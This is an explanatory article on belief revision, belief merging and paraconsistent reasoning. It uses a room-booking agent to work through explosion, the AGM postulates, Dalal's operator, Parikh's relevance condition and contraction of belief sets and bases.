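# Belief revision, belief merging and paraconsistent reasoning for AI agents with inconsistent information

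## What an agent faces when its information conflicts

Belief revision, belief merging and paraconsistent logic are three parts of formal logic that deal with inconsistent information. In this field, an agent is anything that holds information, such as a person, a database, a robot or a program that books meeting rooms. An agent that takes in enough observations and reports will eventually hold some that cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives data-entry errors and multiple sources as common causes of inconsistent information in computers. In belief revision, the agent gives up old beliefs so that a new one fits. Belief merging combines reports from several sources when none of them outranks the rest. With a paraconsistent logic, the agent keeps the contradiction and uses weaker rules of inference to stop it from corrupting other conclusions.

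### The meeting room

Suppose an agent has to book a room for a meeting. It believes three basic statements:

- d: the door is unlocked
- p: the projector works
- u: the room is usable

It also accepts the rule that u holds exactly when d and p both hold. It then receives a message that the room is not usable (not-u).

A statement is basic if it contains no smaller statements joined or altered by words such as "and", "or", "if" and "not". A world is an assignment of true or false to every basic statement in the language. (Logicians also call it an interpretation.) Three basic statements give eight worlds, and the rule excludes four of them, for instance the one in which the door is locked and the room is usable all the same. Four remain:

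| d | p | u | The room |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | open, with a working projector |
| true | false | false | open, but the projector is broken |
| false | true | false | locked, with a working projector inside |
| false | false | false | locked, and the projector is broken too |

A set of statements implies another statement, or has it as a logical consequence, if that statement is true in every world where the whole set is true. So d, p and the rule together imply u. A set is consistent if all its statements are true in at least one world. Before the message, the agent's beliefs fitted exactly one world, the top row. The message excludes that row, and d and p together exclude the other three, so the beliefs and the message are jointly inconsistent.

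Deleting u does not resolve the conflict, because d, p and the rule still imply it. The four statements d, p, the rule and not-u are inconsistent together, but any three of them are consistent. If the agent drops p, the other three hold in the second row of the table, and if it drops d, they hold in the third. If it drops the rule, they hold in a world missing from the table, where the door is unlocked and the projector works but the room is unusable for some other reason, such as a flood. If it drops not-u, it is back where it started. Logic alone does not determine which of the four is wrong.

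*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives an example with the same structure, adapted from a book by Fermé and Hansson. It has five statements: John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, John and Pedro are compatriots, Massaguassú is not a country, and Massaguassú is in Brazil. Any two of these are consistent with each other, but all five together are not.

Drawing more consequences from conflicting information does not remove the conflict. Let Cn(A) be the set of all consequences of a set A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the standard definition, under which Cn meets three conditions: A is part of Cn(A); applying Cn a second time adds nothing; and if A is part of B, then Cn(A) is part of Cn(B). The last condition, called monotony, means that adding premises never removes a consequence. An agent that only adds statements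 and draws conclusions therefore never takes a conclusion back, so it needs separate rules for withdrawing one.

### Why one contradiction is enough

Could the agent simply live with the clash? Not if it reasons by classical logic, the kind that most university courses teach. The agent believes d. It also has p, the rule and not-u, and these three imply not-d: if the projector works and the room is still not usable, the door must be locked. Now add to the language a basic statement x that has nothing to do with the matter, say that the building has no roof. Then:

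1. d.
2. d or x. This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement needs only one true side.
3. x. This follows from line 2 and not-d, because one of the two sides has to be true and it is not d.

Since x could have been any statement, a contradiction implies every statement. This is called explosion. William of Soissons found the argument in the twelfth century, though it is now named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis. The definition of consequence in terms of worlds gives the same result more directly. By that definition, d and not-d imply x if there is no world where d and not-d are both true and x is false. There is no such world, because no world makes d and not-d both true.

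This result is a practical problem for the booking agent. The same three lines prove that the building has a roof. A program that answers yes-or-no questions by testing what its data imply would answer yes to every question.

People do not reason like this or accept such reasoning from others. *Paraconsistent Logic*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the philosopher Mark Colyvan's mock proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote. The proof is that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself, and therefore the hypothesis is true. Each step is classically valid, but a mathematics journal would reject the proof out of hand. A body of information is inconsistent if it implies some statement and also its negation, and trivial if it implies everything. Explosion makes every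 inconsistent body of information trivial. Paraconsistent logics prevent this by giving up a step in the derivation, most often the move from line 2 to line 3, which people use whenever they reason by elimination.

### Belief sets and belief bases

How bad the contradiction is depends partly on how one writes down the agent's beliefs. A belief set is a set of statements K that contains everything it implies, so K = Cn(K). A belief base is a finite list of the statements an agent holds explicitly, and the agent's other beliefs are whatever the list implies. The natural base for the booking agent has three entries, d, p and the rule. The agent's belief set also contains u, "d or the building has no roof", and infinitely many more statements of that sort.

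No real agent works out everything that follows from its beliefs. Isaac Levi, who laid much of the groundwork for the field in the 1970s, took a belief set to contain everything an agent is committed to believing, which is far more than it has in mind. On this view, an agent can fail to believe something in its belief set, just as a person can fail to keep a promise.

By explosion, a belief set that contains a contradiction contains every statement, so the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language. The booking agent ends up with this set after an expansion by not-u, which means adding not-u and all the resulting consequences without removing anything. An agent with contradictory beliefs about the date of a birthday party ends up with the same set, so nobody could work back from it to the original mistake. The base consisting of d, p, the rule and not-u is also inconsistent, but it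 is still a list of four items, and one can search it for an item to remove.

Bases also record which beliefs depend on which others. A simpler agent whose base is just d, p and u has the same belief set as the booking agent, because the two bases are true in the same worlds. The simpler agent believes the rule too, since u and "d and p" agree whenever d, p and u are all true. If both agents then learn not-u, the simpler agent can drop u and keep d and p, but the booking agent can only keep both d and p if it gives up the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a parallel example about two people who expect the same vote in parliament for different reasons. Theorists who work with belief sets can handle such cases, but they have to give each agent a separate priority, from outside the set, over what to give up first.

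### Four ways to end up with a contradiction

The right response to not-u depends on why the message conflicts with what the agent believed. There are four possible reasons, and a different operation fits each.

| What happened | In the meeting-room case | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier belief was wrong | The projector was already broken when the agent came to believe p | Revision: accept not-u and give up what conflicts with it |
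| The world changed | The caretaker has just locked the door | Update: bring the beliefs into line with the new state of the room |
| Equally credible sources disagree | One colleague reports u and another reports not-u | Merging: combine the reports without favouring either |
| Nothing yet settles the matter | Both reports are in, nobody answers the phone, and the booking is due | Paraconsistent reasoning: keep both and limit what follows from them |

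Revision and update are the easiest to confuse, since both begin with a new statement that the agent accepts. Katsuno and Mendelzon separated them in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). They use revision for new information about a static world and update for new information about a world that has changed. They count most changes to databases as updates, such as raising Joe's salary by 5%, where the old figure was correct until the raise.

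The difference affects what an agent may conclude. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If someone tells it that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells it that a person has since put a book on the table, it should conclude nothing about the magazine, which may well be lying next to the book. The agent learns in both cases that there is a book on the table. In the meeting-room case, if the caretaker has just locked the door and the agent wrongly treats this as a correction, it will also start to distrust whoever told it that the door was unlocked, although that person was right at the time.

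Merging differs from both because it doesn't favor new information. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, explain that revision gives one piece of information priority over another, while merging combines several pieces with no strict priority among them, from equally reliable sources. Liberatore (2021), in *Merging with unknown reliability*, argues that equal reliability is not especially common. Even two temperature sensors of the same type differ in reliability if one is older or in a different place. An agent that doesn't know which of two colleagues is more reliable can't conclude that they are equally reliable. Liberatore proposes that such an agent consider every possible distribution of reliability and accept only what is true under all of them, which is cautious and will often leave the agent with few conclusions.

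The last row of the table covers agents that have not noticed a contradiction as well as those that have not decided how to resolve one. With three basic statements, an agent can find any contradiction by checking all eight worlds, but for richer languages (those with "all" and "some", for example) no general algorithm detects every inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that a paraconsistent logic is worth having as the underlying logic even when one removes contradictions as they turn up, because undetected ones could otherwise produce spurious answers. Using such a logic does not require believing that some contradictions are true. Some philosophers do believe this, but it is a separate thesis about truth that a database manager does not need.

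### Instructions

An agent receives instructions as well as information, and an instruction such as "book this room" is neither true nor false. The definitions of consequence and consistency above rely on truth in a world, so they do not apply to instructions. Yet "book this room" and "do not book this room" clearly conflict. Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, discusses the resulting dilemma, which dates back to Jørgensen in 1938. Either logic covers only what can be true or false, which excludes instructions, or it covers instructions too and needs something other than truth to define consequence and consistency for them.

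One candidate is satisfaction, meaning whether the agent does what the instruction says. Another is bindingness, meaning whether the agent has a reason to do it. If satisfaction replaces truth, one can call two instructions consistent when some course of events satisfies both, and much of ordinary logic seems to carry over. Vranas argues that not all of it does, because conditional instructions have three possible values. The agent satisfies "if the projector is broken, book another room" by booking another room when the projector is broken, and violates it by failing to. If the projector works, the agent has done neither, and Vranas calls the instruction avoided. A second instruction, "if the door is unlocked, keep this room", conflicts with the first only in the second row of the table of worlds, where the door is unlocked and the projector is broken. Whether an agent faces contradictory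 instructions can therefore depend on the facts.

Another difference between conflicting reports and conflicting instructions probably matters more in practice. When two reports contradict each other, at least one is false and the agent can go and look, whereas two instructions can conflict without either being a mistake. An agent can consistently believe both that the manager asked for this room and that the director asked for a different one, but it still has to decide whom to obey.

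### Where the theory came from

The theory of belief change grew partly out of work on norms. In the early 1980s, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were studying how legal codes change, before they turned to beliefs. Later authors who applied the resulting theory to norms had to modify it a good deal.

Belief revision also has roots in computing. During the 1970s, programmers needed procedures for changing a database or a program's assumptions without making them incoherent. The best-known result was Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979, which recorded the reasons for each belief so that a program could withdraw the belief when those reasons failed. According to Almeida and Casals, Doyle and London's 1980 bibliography already listed about 250 papers. The systems built in this period ran, but they weren't based on a general account of what makes one way of changing beliefs more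 rational than another. Philosophers, including Levi, were working on that question in the same years. Peter Gärdenfors approached it by studying "if" sentences.

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) brought the two lines of work together in *On the logic of theory change*, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. They studied two operations on a logically closed theory, contracting it to remove a statement and revising it to add one. They set out postulates, which are conditions that any rational operation of this kind should satisfy, and a method for constructing such operations, and proved that the method produces exactly the operations that satisfy the postulates. The approach, called AGM after their initials, still forms the core of the field. Because it works on belief sets, which are infinite, no program can apply it as it stands, and in the 1990s and 2000s other researchers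 extended it to belief bases.

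## Revising beliefs by one new piece of information

The booking agent has accepted that the room is not usable, so it has to give up at least one earlier belief. The AGM postulates do not determine which one. But an agent that meets all of them ranks the worlds by plausibility and revises its beliefs to fit the most plausible worlds in which the new statement is true.

### The eight postulates

Let K be the agent's belief set, s the new statement, K + s the expansion of K by s, and K ∗ s the belief set after revision by s. The sign ∈ means "belongs to" and ⊆ means "is part of". Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran, in *General Belief Revision*, give the postulates in this form:

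| Name | Condition | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ s = Cn(K ∗ s) | Holding beliefs without their consequences |
| Success | s ∈ K ∗ s | Rejecting the new statement |
| Inclusion | K ∗ s ⊆ K + s | Adding anything that K and s do not jointly imply |
| Vacuity | If not-s is not in K, then K + s ⊆ K ∗ s | Giving up a belief when nothing conflicts |
| Consistency | K ∗ s is consistent if s is consistent | Ending in contradiction after a message that could be true |
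| Extensionality | If s and t are equivalent, then K ∗ s = K ∗ t | Reacting to the wording of a message |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (s and t) ⊆ (K ∗ s) + t | Drawing extra conclusions because s and t arrived together |
| Subexpansion | If not-t is not in K ∗ s, then (K ∗ s) + t ⊆ K ∗ (s and t) | Losing conclusions because s and t arrived together |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the first six postulates. An agent that obeys it accepts whatever it hears, and if it hears a contradiction, it believes every statement.

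When s is compatible with K, inclusion and vacuity together require the agent to expand by s and do nothing else. If the booking agent had held no view about the projector, not-u would not have conflicted with its beliefs, so it would have kept d and the rule and concluded that the projector is broken. When s conflicts with K, the two postulates have no effect, because vacuity no longer applies and K + s is the whole language, so inclusion holds whatever the agent does.

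The last two postulates concern messages in two parts. Three digits represent a world by giving the values of d, p and u, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so 100 is the world where the door is unlocked, the projector is broken and the room is unusable. Suppose that the rule is beyond doubt, and that an agent told not-u concludes that exactly one of door and projector has failed, which leaves 100 and 010. A longer message, that the room is not usable and that door and projector have not both failed, should lead to the same beliefs, because the agent concludes the extra part from not-u anyway. If the longer message makes it blame the projector, it violates superexpansion. If a different agent blames the projector when told only not-u, but the longer message makes it unsure, it violates subexpansion, because the extra part is consistent with what it believes after hearing only not-u.

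### Six postulates for a finite language

With finitely many basic statements, a single statement k can stand for the whole infinite belief set, as long as k is true in exactly the worlds where all the agent's beliefs are true. In 1991 Katsuno and Mendelzon used this to restate the postulates for an operator ∘ that takes two statements and returns a third. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2022), in *On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP*, list them as follows:

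- R1: k ∘ s implies s.
- R2: If k and s are consistent together, k ∘ s is equivalent to "k and s".
- R3: If s is consistent, so is k ∘ s.
- R4: If k is equivalent to k′ and s to s′, then k ∘ s is equivalent to k′ ∘ s′.
- R5: "(k ∘ s) and t" implies k ∘ (s and t).
- R6: If k ∘ s and t are consistent together, then k ∘ (s and t) implies "(k ∘ s) and t".

R1 is success, R2 combines inclusion with vacuity, R3 is consistency, and R5 and R6 are superexpansion and subexpansion. Closure is no longer needed, since k stands for all its consequences.

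R4 is stricter than extensionality because it covers the old beliefs as well as the new statement. Two agents with equivalent beliefs, such as the booking agent and the simpler agent whose base is d, p and u, must give up the same beliefs on learning not-u. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, report that most specialists find this too restrictive. They weaken R4 to cover only the new statement, which they consider closer to what Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (AGM) meant.

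### From the postulates to a ranking of worlds

A plausibility ordering for k ranks all worlds from most to least plausible. Ties are allowed, but any two worlds must be comparable, and the ranking must be transitive: if w is at least as plausible as v, and v is at least as plausible as x, then w is at least as plausible as x. The ordering is faithful to k if the worlds where k is true share the top rank and all other worlds come below them. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that an operator satisfies R1 to R6 exactly when there is a faithful ordering for each k (the same one for equivalent statements) such that:

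worlds of k ∘ s = the most plausible worlds among those where s is true

Adam Grove had proved a version for belief sets in 1988. He pictured the ranking as nested spheres around the agent's beliefs. He borrowed the image from David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be the case if something false were true.

An agent that follows such a ranking satisfies the postulates. It picks only worlds where s is true (R1), and if there are any, at least one ranks highest among them, so the agent has a world to pick (R3). If s is true in some of the k-worlds, those are the top-ranked s-worlds, so the agent picks exactly those (R2). Equivalent statements have the same worlds and the same ordering, so they lead to the same choice (R4). R5 and R6 hold because, if a second statement is true in some of the top-ranked s-worlds, those are exactly the top-ranked worlds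 where both statements are true.

The other direction is more surprising because it derives a ranking from an operator known only to satisfy R1 to R6. For any two worlds w and v, a finite language has a statement that is true in exactly those two worlds. By R1 and R3, revising k by this statement leaves w, v or both. We count w as at least as plausible as v if w remains. Any two worlds are then comparable, and by R2 the k-worlds rank highest.

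Transitivity needs R5 and R6. Suppose w is at least as plausible as v, and v is at least as plausible as x. Revise k by the statement true in just these three worlds, and call the surviving worlds S. R5 and R6 together imply that if S contains at least one member of a pair, then revising by that pair alone leaves exactly the members that are in S. If S contained v but not w, revising by the pair w and v would leave only v, contradicting the assumption that w is at least as plausible as v. If S contained only x, revising by the pair v and x would leave only x, contradicting the assumption that v is at least as plausible as x. So w is in S, which means it survives revision by the pair w and x and is at least as plausible as x. The same comparison of a large set with its pairs shows that for every s the operator picks the top-ranked s-worlds.

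Economists similarly infer a person's preferences from choices between pairs of goods. Jin and Thielscher point out that in a finite language, an agent's reactions to all possible messages determine exactly one ordering.

### The room, worked through

Calculating a result requires a specific ordering of the worlds. *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* (Dalal, 1988) proposed one that needs only k and the list of basic statements. Dalal's operator starts with the worlds where k is true. If s is false in all of them, it adds every world that differs from one of them on a single basic statement, and repeats this step until s is true in at least one of the worlds collected. It then keeps only the worlds where s is true. The number of basic statements on which two worlds differ is their Hamming distance, so the operator ranks each world by its Hamming distance from the nearest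 world where k is true.

This ranking is faithful, so the operator satisfies R1 to R6. According to *Revision Operators With Compact Representations*, it is the only one of the few well-known ready-made operators that satisfies all the AGM postulates.

The booking agent starts from the single world 111. Four worlds make not-u true:

| World (d, p, u) | Distance from 111 | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
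| 110 | 1 | No |
| 100 | 2 | Yes |
| 010 | 2 | Yes |
| 000 | 3 | Yes |

Suppose first that the rule is fixed, perhaps because "usable" means that one can get in and show slides. Dalal calls such a statement protected, meaning that it must still hold after the revision. The agent then revises by "not-u and the rule", which excludes 110. The nearest remaining worlds are 100 and 010, so the agent concludes that either the door or the projector has failed, but not which. It rules out 000, where both have failed, because that world is farther away.

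If the rule is an ordinary belief, 110 is allowed and is the closest option, at distance 1. The agent then gives up the rule and believes that the door is unlocked and the projector works, but the room is unusable. Hamming distance counts only changes to basic statements, and the rule is not one, so breaking it adds nothing to the distance, whereas 100 and 010 each change a basic statement in addition to u.

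Engineers face the fixed-rule version when they diagnose faults. They have a description of how a device works, the assumption that each component is normal, and an observation that doesn't fit. If they protect the description and revise the assumptions, Dalal's operator returns the diagnoses with the fewest faulty components. Suppose that either component b has failed, or c, d and e all have. Dalal reports that his operator returns only b, while Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis includes both possibilities. Counting faults is sensible when failures are independent and about equally likely, but it is a poor guide if a single power cut could have disabled both the electronic lock and the projector. In that case, the booking agent should take 000 seriously.

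### What the postulates leave open

The agent gave up the rule in one calculation and kept it in the other. Both calculations satisfy every postulate, and so would many other reactions. Suppose the rule is fixed again, and the agent tested the projector a minute ago but has only a week-old remark about the door. It can rank 010 above 100 and conclude that the door is locked. An agent with the opposite evidence can rank 100 higher and conclude that the projector is at fault. Without a fixed rule, an agent can rank the seven worlds other than 111 in 47,293 ways, allowing ties. Each ranking is faithful to the agent's beliefs, and each gives a different pattern of revision.

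So the postulates do not determine which beliefs are firmest. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, illustrates this with someone who believes that Saturnia is hot and Urania is cold, and then learns that the two countries have very similar climates. One of the original beliefs must be given up, but AGM does not determine which. Choosing between them requires information from outside the theory, and Almeida and Casals note that AGM offers little guidance on how to obtain it from users, data or experts.

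Extra postulates can narrow the choice of operator. Dalal required fairness, meaning that the agent should not pick arbitrarily among equally good outcomes and that renaming the basic statements should make no difference. *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators* (2021) gives a set of extra postulates that single out Dalal's operator, including neutrality, which similarly requires equal treatment of basic statements. But equal treatment is reasonable only if the agent has no idea which of its beliefs are less certain. Gärdenfors held that an agent choosing between a law of nature and a single fact should generally keep the law, because it explains more. Dalal's operator did the opposite when it gave up the rule to keep d and p.

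### Do the postulates require minimal change?

Many authors describe AGM as a theory of minimal change, in which the agent should give up only the beliefs it must. Schwind and colleagues, for example, list minimal change as one of the three ideas behind the postulates, along with accepting the new statement and staying consistent.

Full-meet revision is a counterexample. An agent that uses it adds s if s is compatible with its beliefs. Otherwise, it discards everything it believed and keeps only s and the consequences of s. This operator satisfies all eight postulates, which is easy to check with the theorem because the operator corresponds to an ordering with two ranks, the k-worlds on top and all other worlds tied below.

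Suppose the booking agent also believes m, that the meeting starts at noon. If the rule is protected, a full-meet agent that learns not-u no longer has any belief about when the meeting starts, and it stops believing that at least one of the door and the projector is in order. Dalal's operator keeps both beliefs. Dalal mentioned the full-meet operator in 1988 and called it trivial.

In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott concludes that minimal change was never the basis of the theory, although its founders and followers, himself included, had often said it was. Of the eight postulates, only inclusion and vacuity can be read as requiring minimal change, and neither limits what an agent gives up when new information conflicts with its beliefs.

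He also argues that minimal change is hard even to define for belief sets. Rott proves that no two outcomes of a conflict can be ranked by whether the beliefs on which one differs from K are a proper subset of those on which the other differs. Suppose one agent ends up believing d, p and not-u, and another only not-u. The second agent has lost d, which the first has kept. But the first now believes "d and not-u", which was not in K and which the second does not believe, so each has made a change that the other has not. The same happens in every conflict, because each old belief that survives combines with the new statement to form beliefs the agent did not hold before.

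A defender can answer that the theorem supplies the missing measure, because the agent moves to the s-worlds closest to what it believed, and that is a minimal change by the agent's own ranking. Rott replies that if the postulates do not protect old beliefs in a conflict, a theorem that merely restates them cannot either. The ranking might also have nothing to do with closeness, since one could mathematically reverse the order and talk of the farthest worlds instead.

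Rott seems to be right about the postulates. They do ensure that an agent's reactions to different messages fit together, which is why a single ranking can account for all of them. A full-meet agent is coherent in this sense, although it forgets a great deal. It is also unclear whether an agent should always keep as much as it can. With the rule fixed, the booking agent could keep d by blaming the projector, or keep p by blaming the door. Dalal's operator gives up both individual beliefs, because choosing between them without evidence would be arbitrary.

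### Parikh's relevance condition

Forgetting when the meeting starts because the room is unusable is still plainly a mistake, and Parikh proposed a further postulate to exclude it. Suppose one can divide the basic statements into two groups, G and H, so that K = Cn(x, y), where x uses only statements from G and y only statements from H. In that case K splits between G and H. If the new statement s uses only statements from G, Parikh requires that

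K ∗ s = (Cn(x) ∗′ s) + y

where ∗′ is a revision operator for the language of G. In words, the agent revises the part of its beliefs that s concerns and leaves the rest alone. Parikh's example is a person who believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and then meets Susan and finds that she is not. The belief about Barbara should stay. It might have to change if the person also believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a successful model, because then the beliefs would not split.

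Full-meet revision violates this condition. The booking agent's beliefs split between {d, p, u} and {m}, so the condition requires a message about the room to leave m unchanged. Dalal's operator satisfies it, since changing m as well would only increase the distance. Parikh proved that his condition is compatible with the first six AGM postulates. *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) reports that later work extended this result to all eight postulates.

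The condition protects only the beliefs that the split separates from the new information. Parikh's operator applies full-meet revision to the affected part, so with the rule protected, his booking agent would keep m but lose everything else it believed about the door and projector. If an agent's beliefs cannot be split into separate parts, the condition places no limit on what it discards. Aravanis and colleagues accept that the condition covers only a special case and call it a first step.

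Parikh also had to give up superexpansion, at least for his own operator. Suppose an agent believes d and m, and hears that the door is locked or the meeting has moved from noon. Parikh's operator discards both beliefs because the new information concerns both topics. If the agent then adds that the door is unlocked or the meeting has moved, it can infer that the meeting has moved, but it no longer has a view about the door. Had it heard both statements at once, they would have amounted to "the meeting has moved", which has nothing to do with the door, and it would have kept d. This difference violates superexpansion. Parikh thought the postulate was wrong in general, but Dalal's operator satisfies both it and the relevance condition. In this example, an agent can avoid the clash by giving up less than the whole affected topic. The conflict between Parikh's condition and the best-known postulates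 for repeated revision is harder to avoid, because the two are incompatible.

The condition also makes the result depend on which statements count as basic. Parikh imagines that he believes his children, Vikram and Uma, are out at the cinema together, and then finds Uma at home. If the basic statements are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", his beliefs split into one about each child, and he must go on believing that Vikram is out. If they are "Uma is home" and "either both are home or neither is", he must go on believing that the two are together, and so conclude that Vikram is home as well. The second choice gives the sensible answer, but someone has to choose the basic statements before the new information arrives.

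The booking agent has the same problem. Its beliefs about the room are true in just one world, 111, so they split completely into d, p and u. If the rule is not protected, not-u concerns only u, so the agent must keep both d and p, which gives 110, and it loses the rule. Every operator that satisfies Parikh's condition gives this result, whatever its ranking. Under the condition, whether beliefs are connected depends on the belief set as a whole, where the rule is just another consequence of d, p and u. To keep the rule, the agent has to protect it explicitly or keep a separate record of which beliefs it derived from which.

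## Withdrawing a belief and tracking what supports it

An agent can lose its reason for a belief without learning that the belief is false. Suppose the booking agent believes d, that the door is unlocked, because of a note, and the note turns out to be about another building. The agent should stop believing d, but it has no reason to believe not-d. Giving up a belief without accepting its negation is called contraction. The agent should also give up beliefs that depended on d unless something else supports them, but a belief set does not record what supports each belief.

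### Contraction and its link to revision

Write K ÷ s for the belief set after contraction by s. The AGM postulates for contraction are:

| Name | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ s = Cn(K ÷ s) | The agent still believes whatever its beliefs imply |
| Success | s ∉ K ÷ s, unless s is a logical truth | The agent stops believing s |
| Inclusion | K ÷ s ⊆ K | It gains no beliefs |
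| Vacuity | If s ∉ K, then K ÷ s = K | If it did not believe s, nothing changes |
| Extensionality | If s and t are equivalent, then K ÷ s = K ÷ t | Wording makes no difference |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ s) + s | Adding s back restores every old belief |
| Conjunctive overlap | (K ÷ s) ∩ (K ÷ t) ⊆ K ÷ (s and t) | A belief that survives the loss of s and the loss of t survives the loss of "s and t" |
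| Conjunctive inclusion | If s ∉ K ÷ (s and t), then K ÷ (s and t) ⊆ K ÷ s | If giving up "s and t" costs the agent s, it keeps nothing that it would lose in giving up s alone |

To stop believing s, an agent has to allow at least one world where s is false. An agent that satisfies all eight postulates keeps the worlds it already allowed and adds the most plausible worlds where s is false. Suppose the rule is fixed again, worlds are ranked by Dalal's distance, and the booking agent allows only 111. When it contracts by u, it adds 100 and 010. It no longer believes d, p or u, but it still believes the rule and that at least one of the door and the projector is in order.

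If the agent now expands by not-u, it strikes out 111 and is left with 100 and 010, exactly the result of revising by not-u. This holds in general, and the equation is known as the Levi identity, after Isaac Levi:

K ∗ s = (K ÷ not-s) + s

The Harper identity, after William Harper, runs the other way:

K ÷ s = K ∩ (K ∗ not-s)

The agent finds what it would still believe without u by working out what it would believe on learning not-u, then keeping the old beliefs it would still hold in that case. It can therefore use one plausibility ordering both to revise beliefs and to withdraw them.

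### The dispute over recovery

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls recovery the most debated postulate of belief change. It looks right in some cases. For example, someone who loses and then regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket seems to have her original beliefs back.

In the standard counterexample to recovery, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then points out that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

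The beliefs come back because the reader never gave up certain conditionals. "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" follows from "Cleopatra had a son", so it was in the belief set from the start. Contraction adds only worlds where she had no child, and the conditional is true in all of them, so it survives. The same mechanism can lead someone to infer a major offence from a minor one. Suppose someone who believes that George is a mass murderer gives up the belief that he is a criminal, and with it the belief in the murders. If this person then learns that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, they must conclude that he is a mass murderer.

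One reply is that the reader of the novel did more than contract by "Cleopatra had a child". The reader stopped trusting a source, and so withdrew the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, along with anything else that rested on the book. Recovery concerns giving up a single statement, so the example does not refute it. This seems fair, but an agent that stops trusting the book needs a record of what came from it.

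Dropping recovery also has a drawback, because the other five basic postulates allow an agent to discard everything except logical truths whenever it contracts by something it believes. Core-retainment was meant as a milder safeguard. It lets an agent lose a belief q only if q helps to imply s, meaning that some part of K does not imply s by itself but does together with q. For belief sets, however, core-retainment restores recovery. If some set implies s together with the conditional "if s then q", then the set alone implies "if (if s then q), then s", which is logically equivalent to s. The conditional therefore never helps to imply s, so the agent has to keep it, and q returns as soon as the agent believes s again.

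Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, an operation that does not satisfy recovery. To give up s, the agent adds not only the most plausible worlds where s is false but also every other world at least as plausible as those. As a result, giving up one belief can force the agent to give up an unrelated one. In the encyclopedia's example, a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. But if her belief about the play is at least as firm as her belief about the car, giving up the first also adds worlds where the car is gone, so she loses both beliefs. Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement for recovery has won wide acceptance.

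This dispute does not affect revision, because under the Levi identity the final expansion by s removes every world where s is false, including any extra ones that a contraction without recovery added.

### Contracting a base

Suppose the agent works directly on its base {d, p, rule}, and the rule has no special protection. To stop believing u, it has to give up at least one of the three entries. Partial meet contraction, the method in the original AGM paper, starts from the remainders, which are the largest parts of the base that do not imply u:

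- {p, rule}
- {d, rule}
- {d, p}

A selection function picks the best of these remainders, and the agent keeps only what the chosen ones share. If it trusts the note about the door least, it picks {p, rule} and loses only d. If it is sure of the rule but cannot choose between door and projector, it picks {p, rule} and {d, rule} and keeps only the rule. It then also stops believing "d or p", that at least one of the two is in order, because that sentence was never on the list and was believed only because d and p were. Contracting the belief set preserved "d or p".

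The Cleopatra example is not a problem for a belief base that stores the son and the daughter as separate entries. To stop believing that Cleopatra had a child, the reader has to drop both entries, and adding "Cleopatra had a child" afterward restores neither.

Kernel contraction starts from the u-kernels, which are sets of entries that imply u and have no smaller subset that does. An incision function picks at least one entry from every u-kernel, and the agent removes the picked entries. The base {d, p, rule} has only one u-kernel, the whole base, and here the two methods allow the same outcomes.

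They differ when one entry takes part in several derivations. Suppose a different base has these entries:

- the door is unlocked
- the caretaker is on duty
- if the door is unlocked or the caretaker is on duty, the room is usable

There are two u-kernels, one containing the conditional and the belief about the door, the other containing the conditional and the belief about the caretaker. An incision function may remove the door belief from the first and the conditional from the second, which leaves only the caretaker belief. Removing the door belief is unnecessary, because it cannot be used to derive u once the conditional is gone. Partial meet contraction cannot produce this result.

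The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson captured the difference in postulates for bases. Suppose an agent contracts a base A by s and loses an entry q.

- **Relevance:** there is a set A′ with A ÷ s ⊆ A′ ⊆ A that does not imply s, but implies it once one adds q.
- **Core-retainment:** there is a set A′ ⊆ A that does not imply s, but implies it once one adds q.

Removing the belief about the door satisfies core-retainment, because that belief helps the conditional to imply u. It violates relevance, because any suitable A′ would have to contain the belief about the caretaker, and could not also contain the conditional without implying u. Hansson proved that an operation on a base is a partial meet contraction exactly when it satisfies success, inclusion, relevance and uniformity. Uniformity requires that if the subsets of the base that imply s are the same as those that imply t, contracting by either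 gives the same result.

### A second source for the same belief

Now a colleague who has just used the room reports that it is usable, and the agent adds u to its base. The new base {d, p, rule, u} has the same consequences as {d, p, rule}. Then the note about the door turns out to be worthless, and the agent removes d. This leaves {p, rule, u}, and the agent should still believe u because the colleague never relied on the note. Without the colleague's report, only {p, rule} would remain and the agent would lose u. The agent should treat the two bases differently because they record different evidence for the same beliefs.

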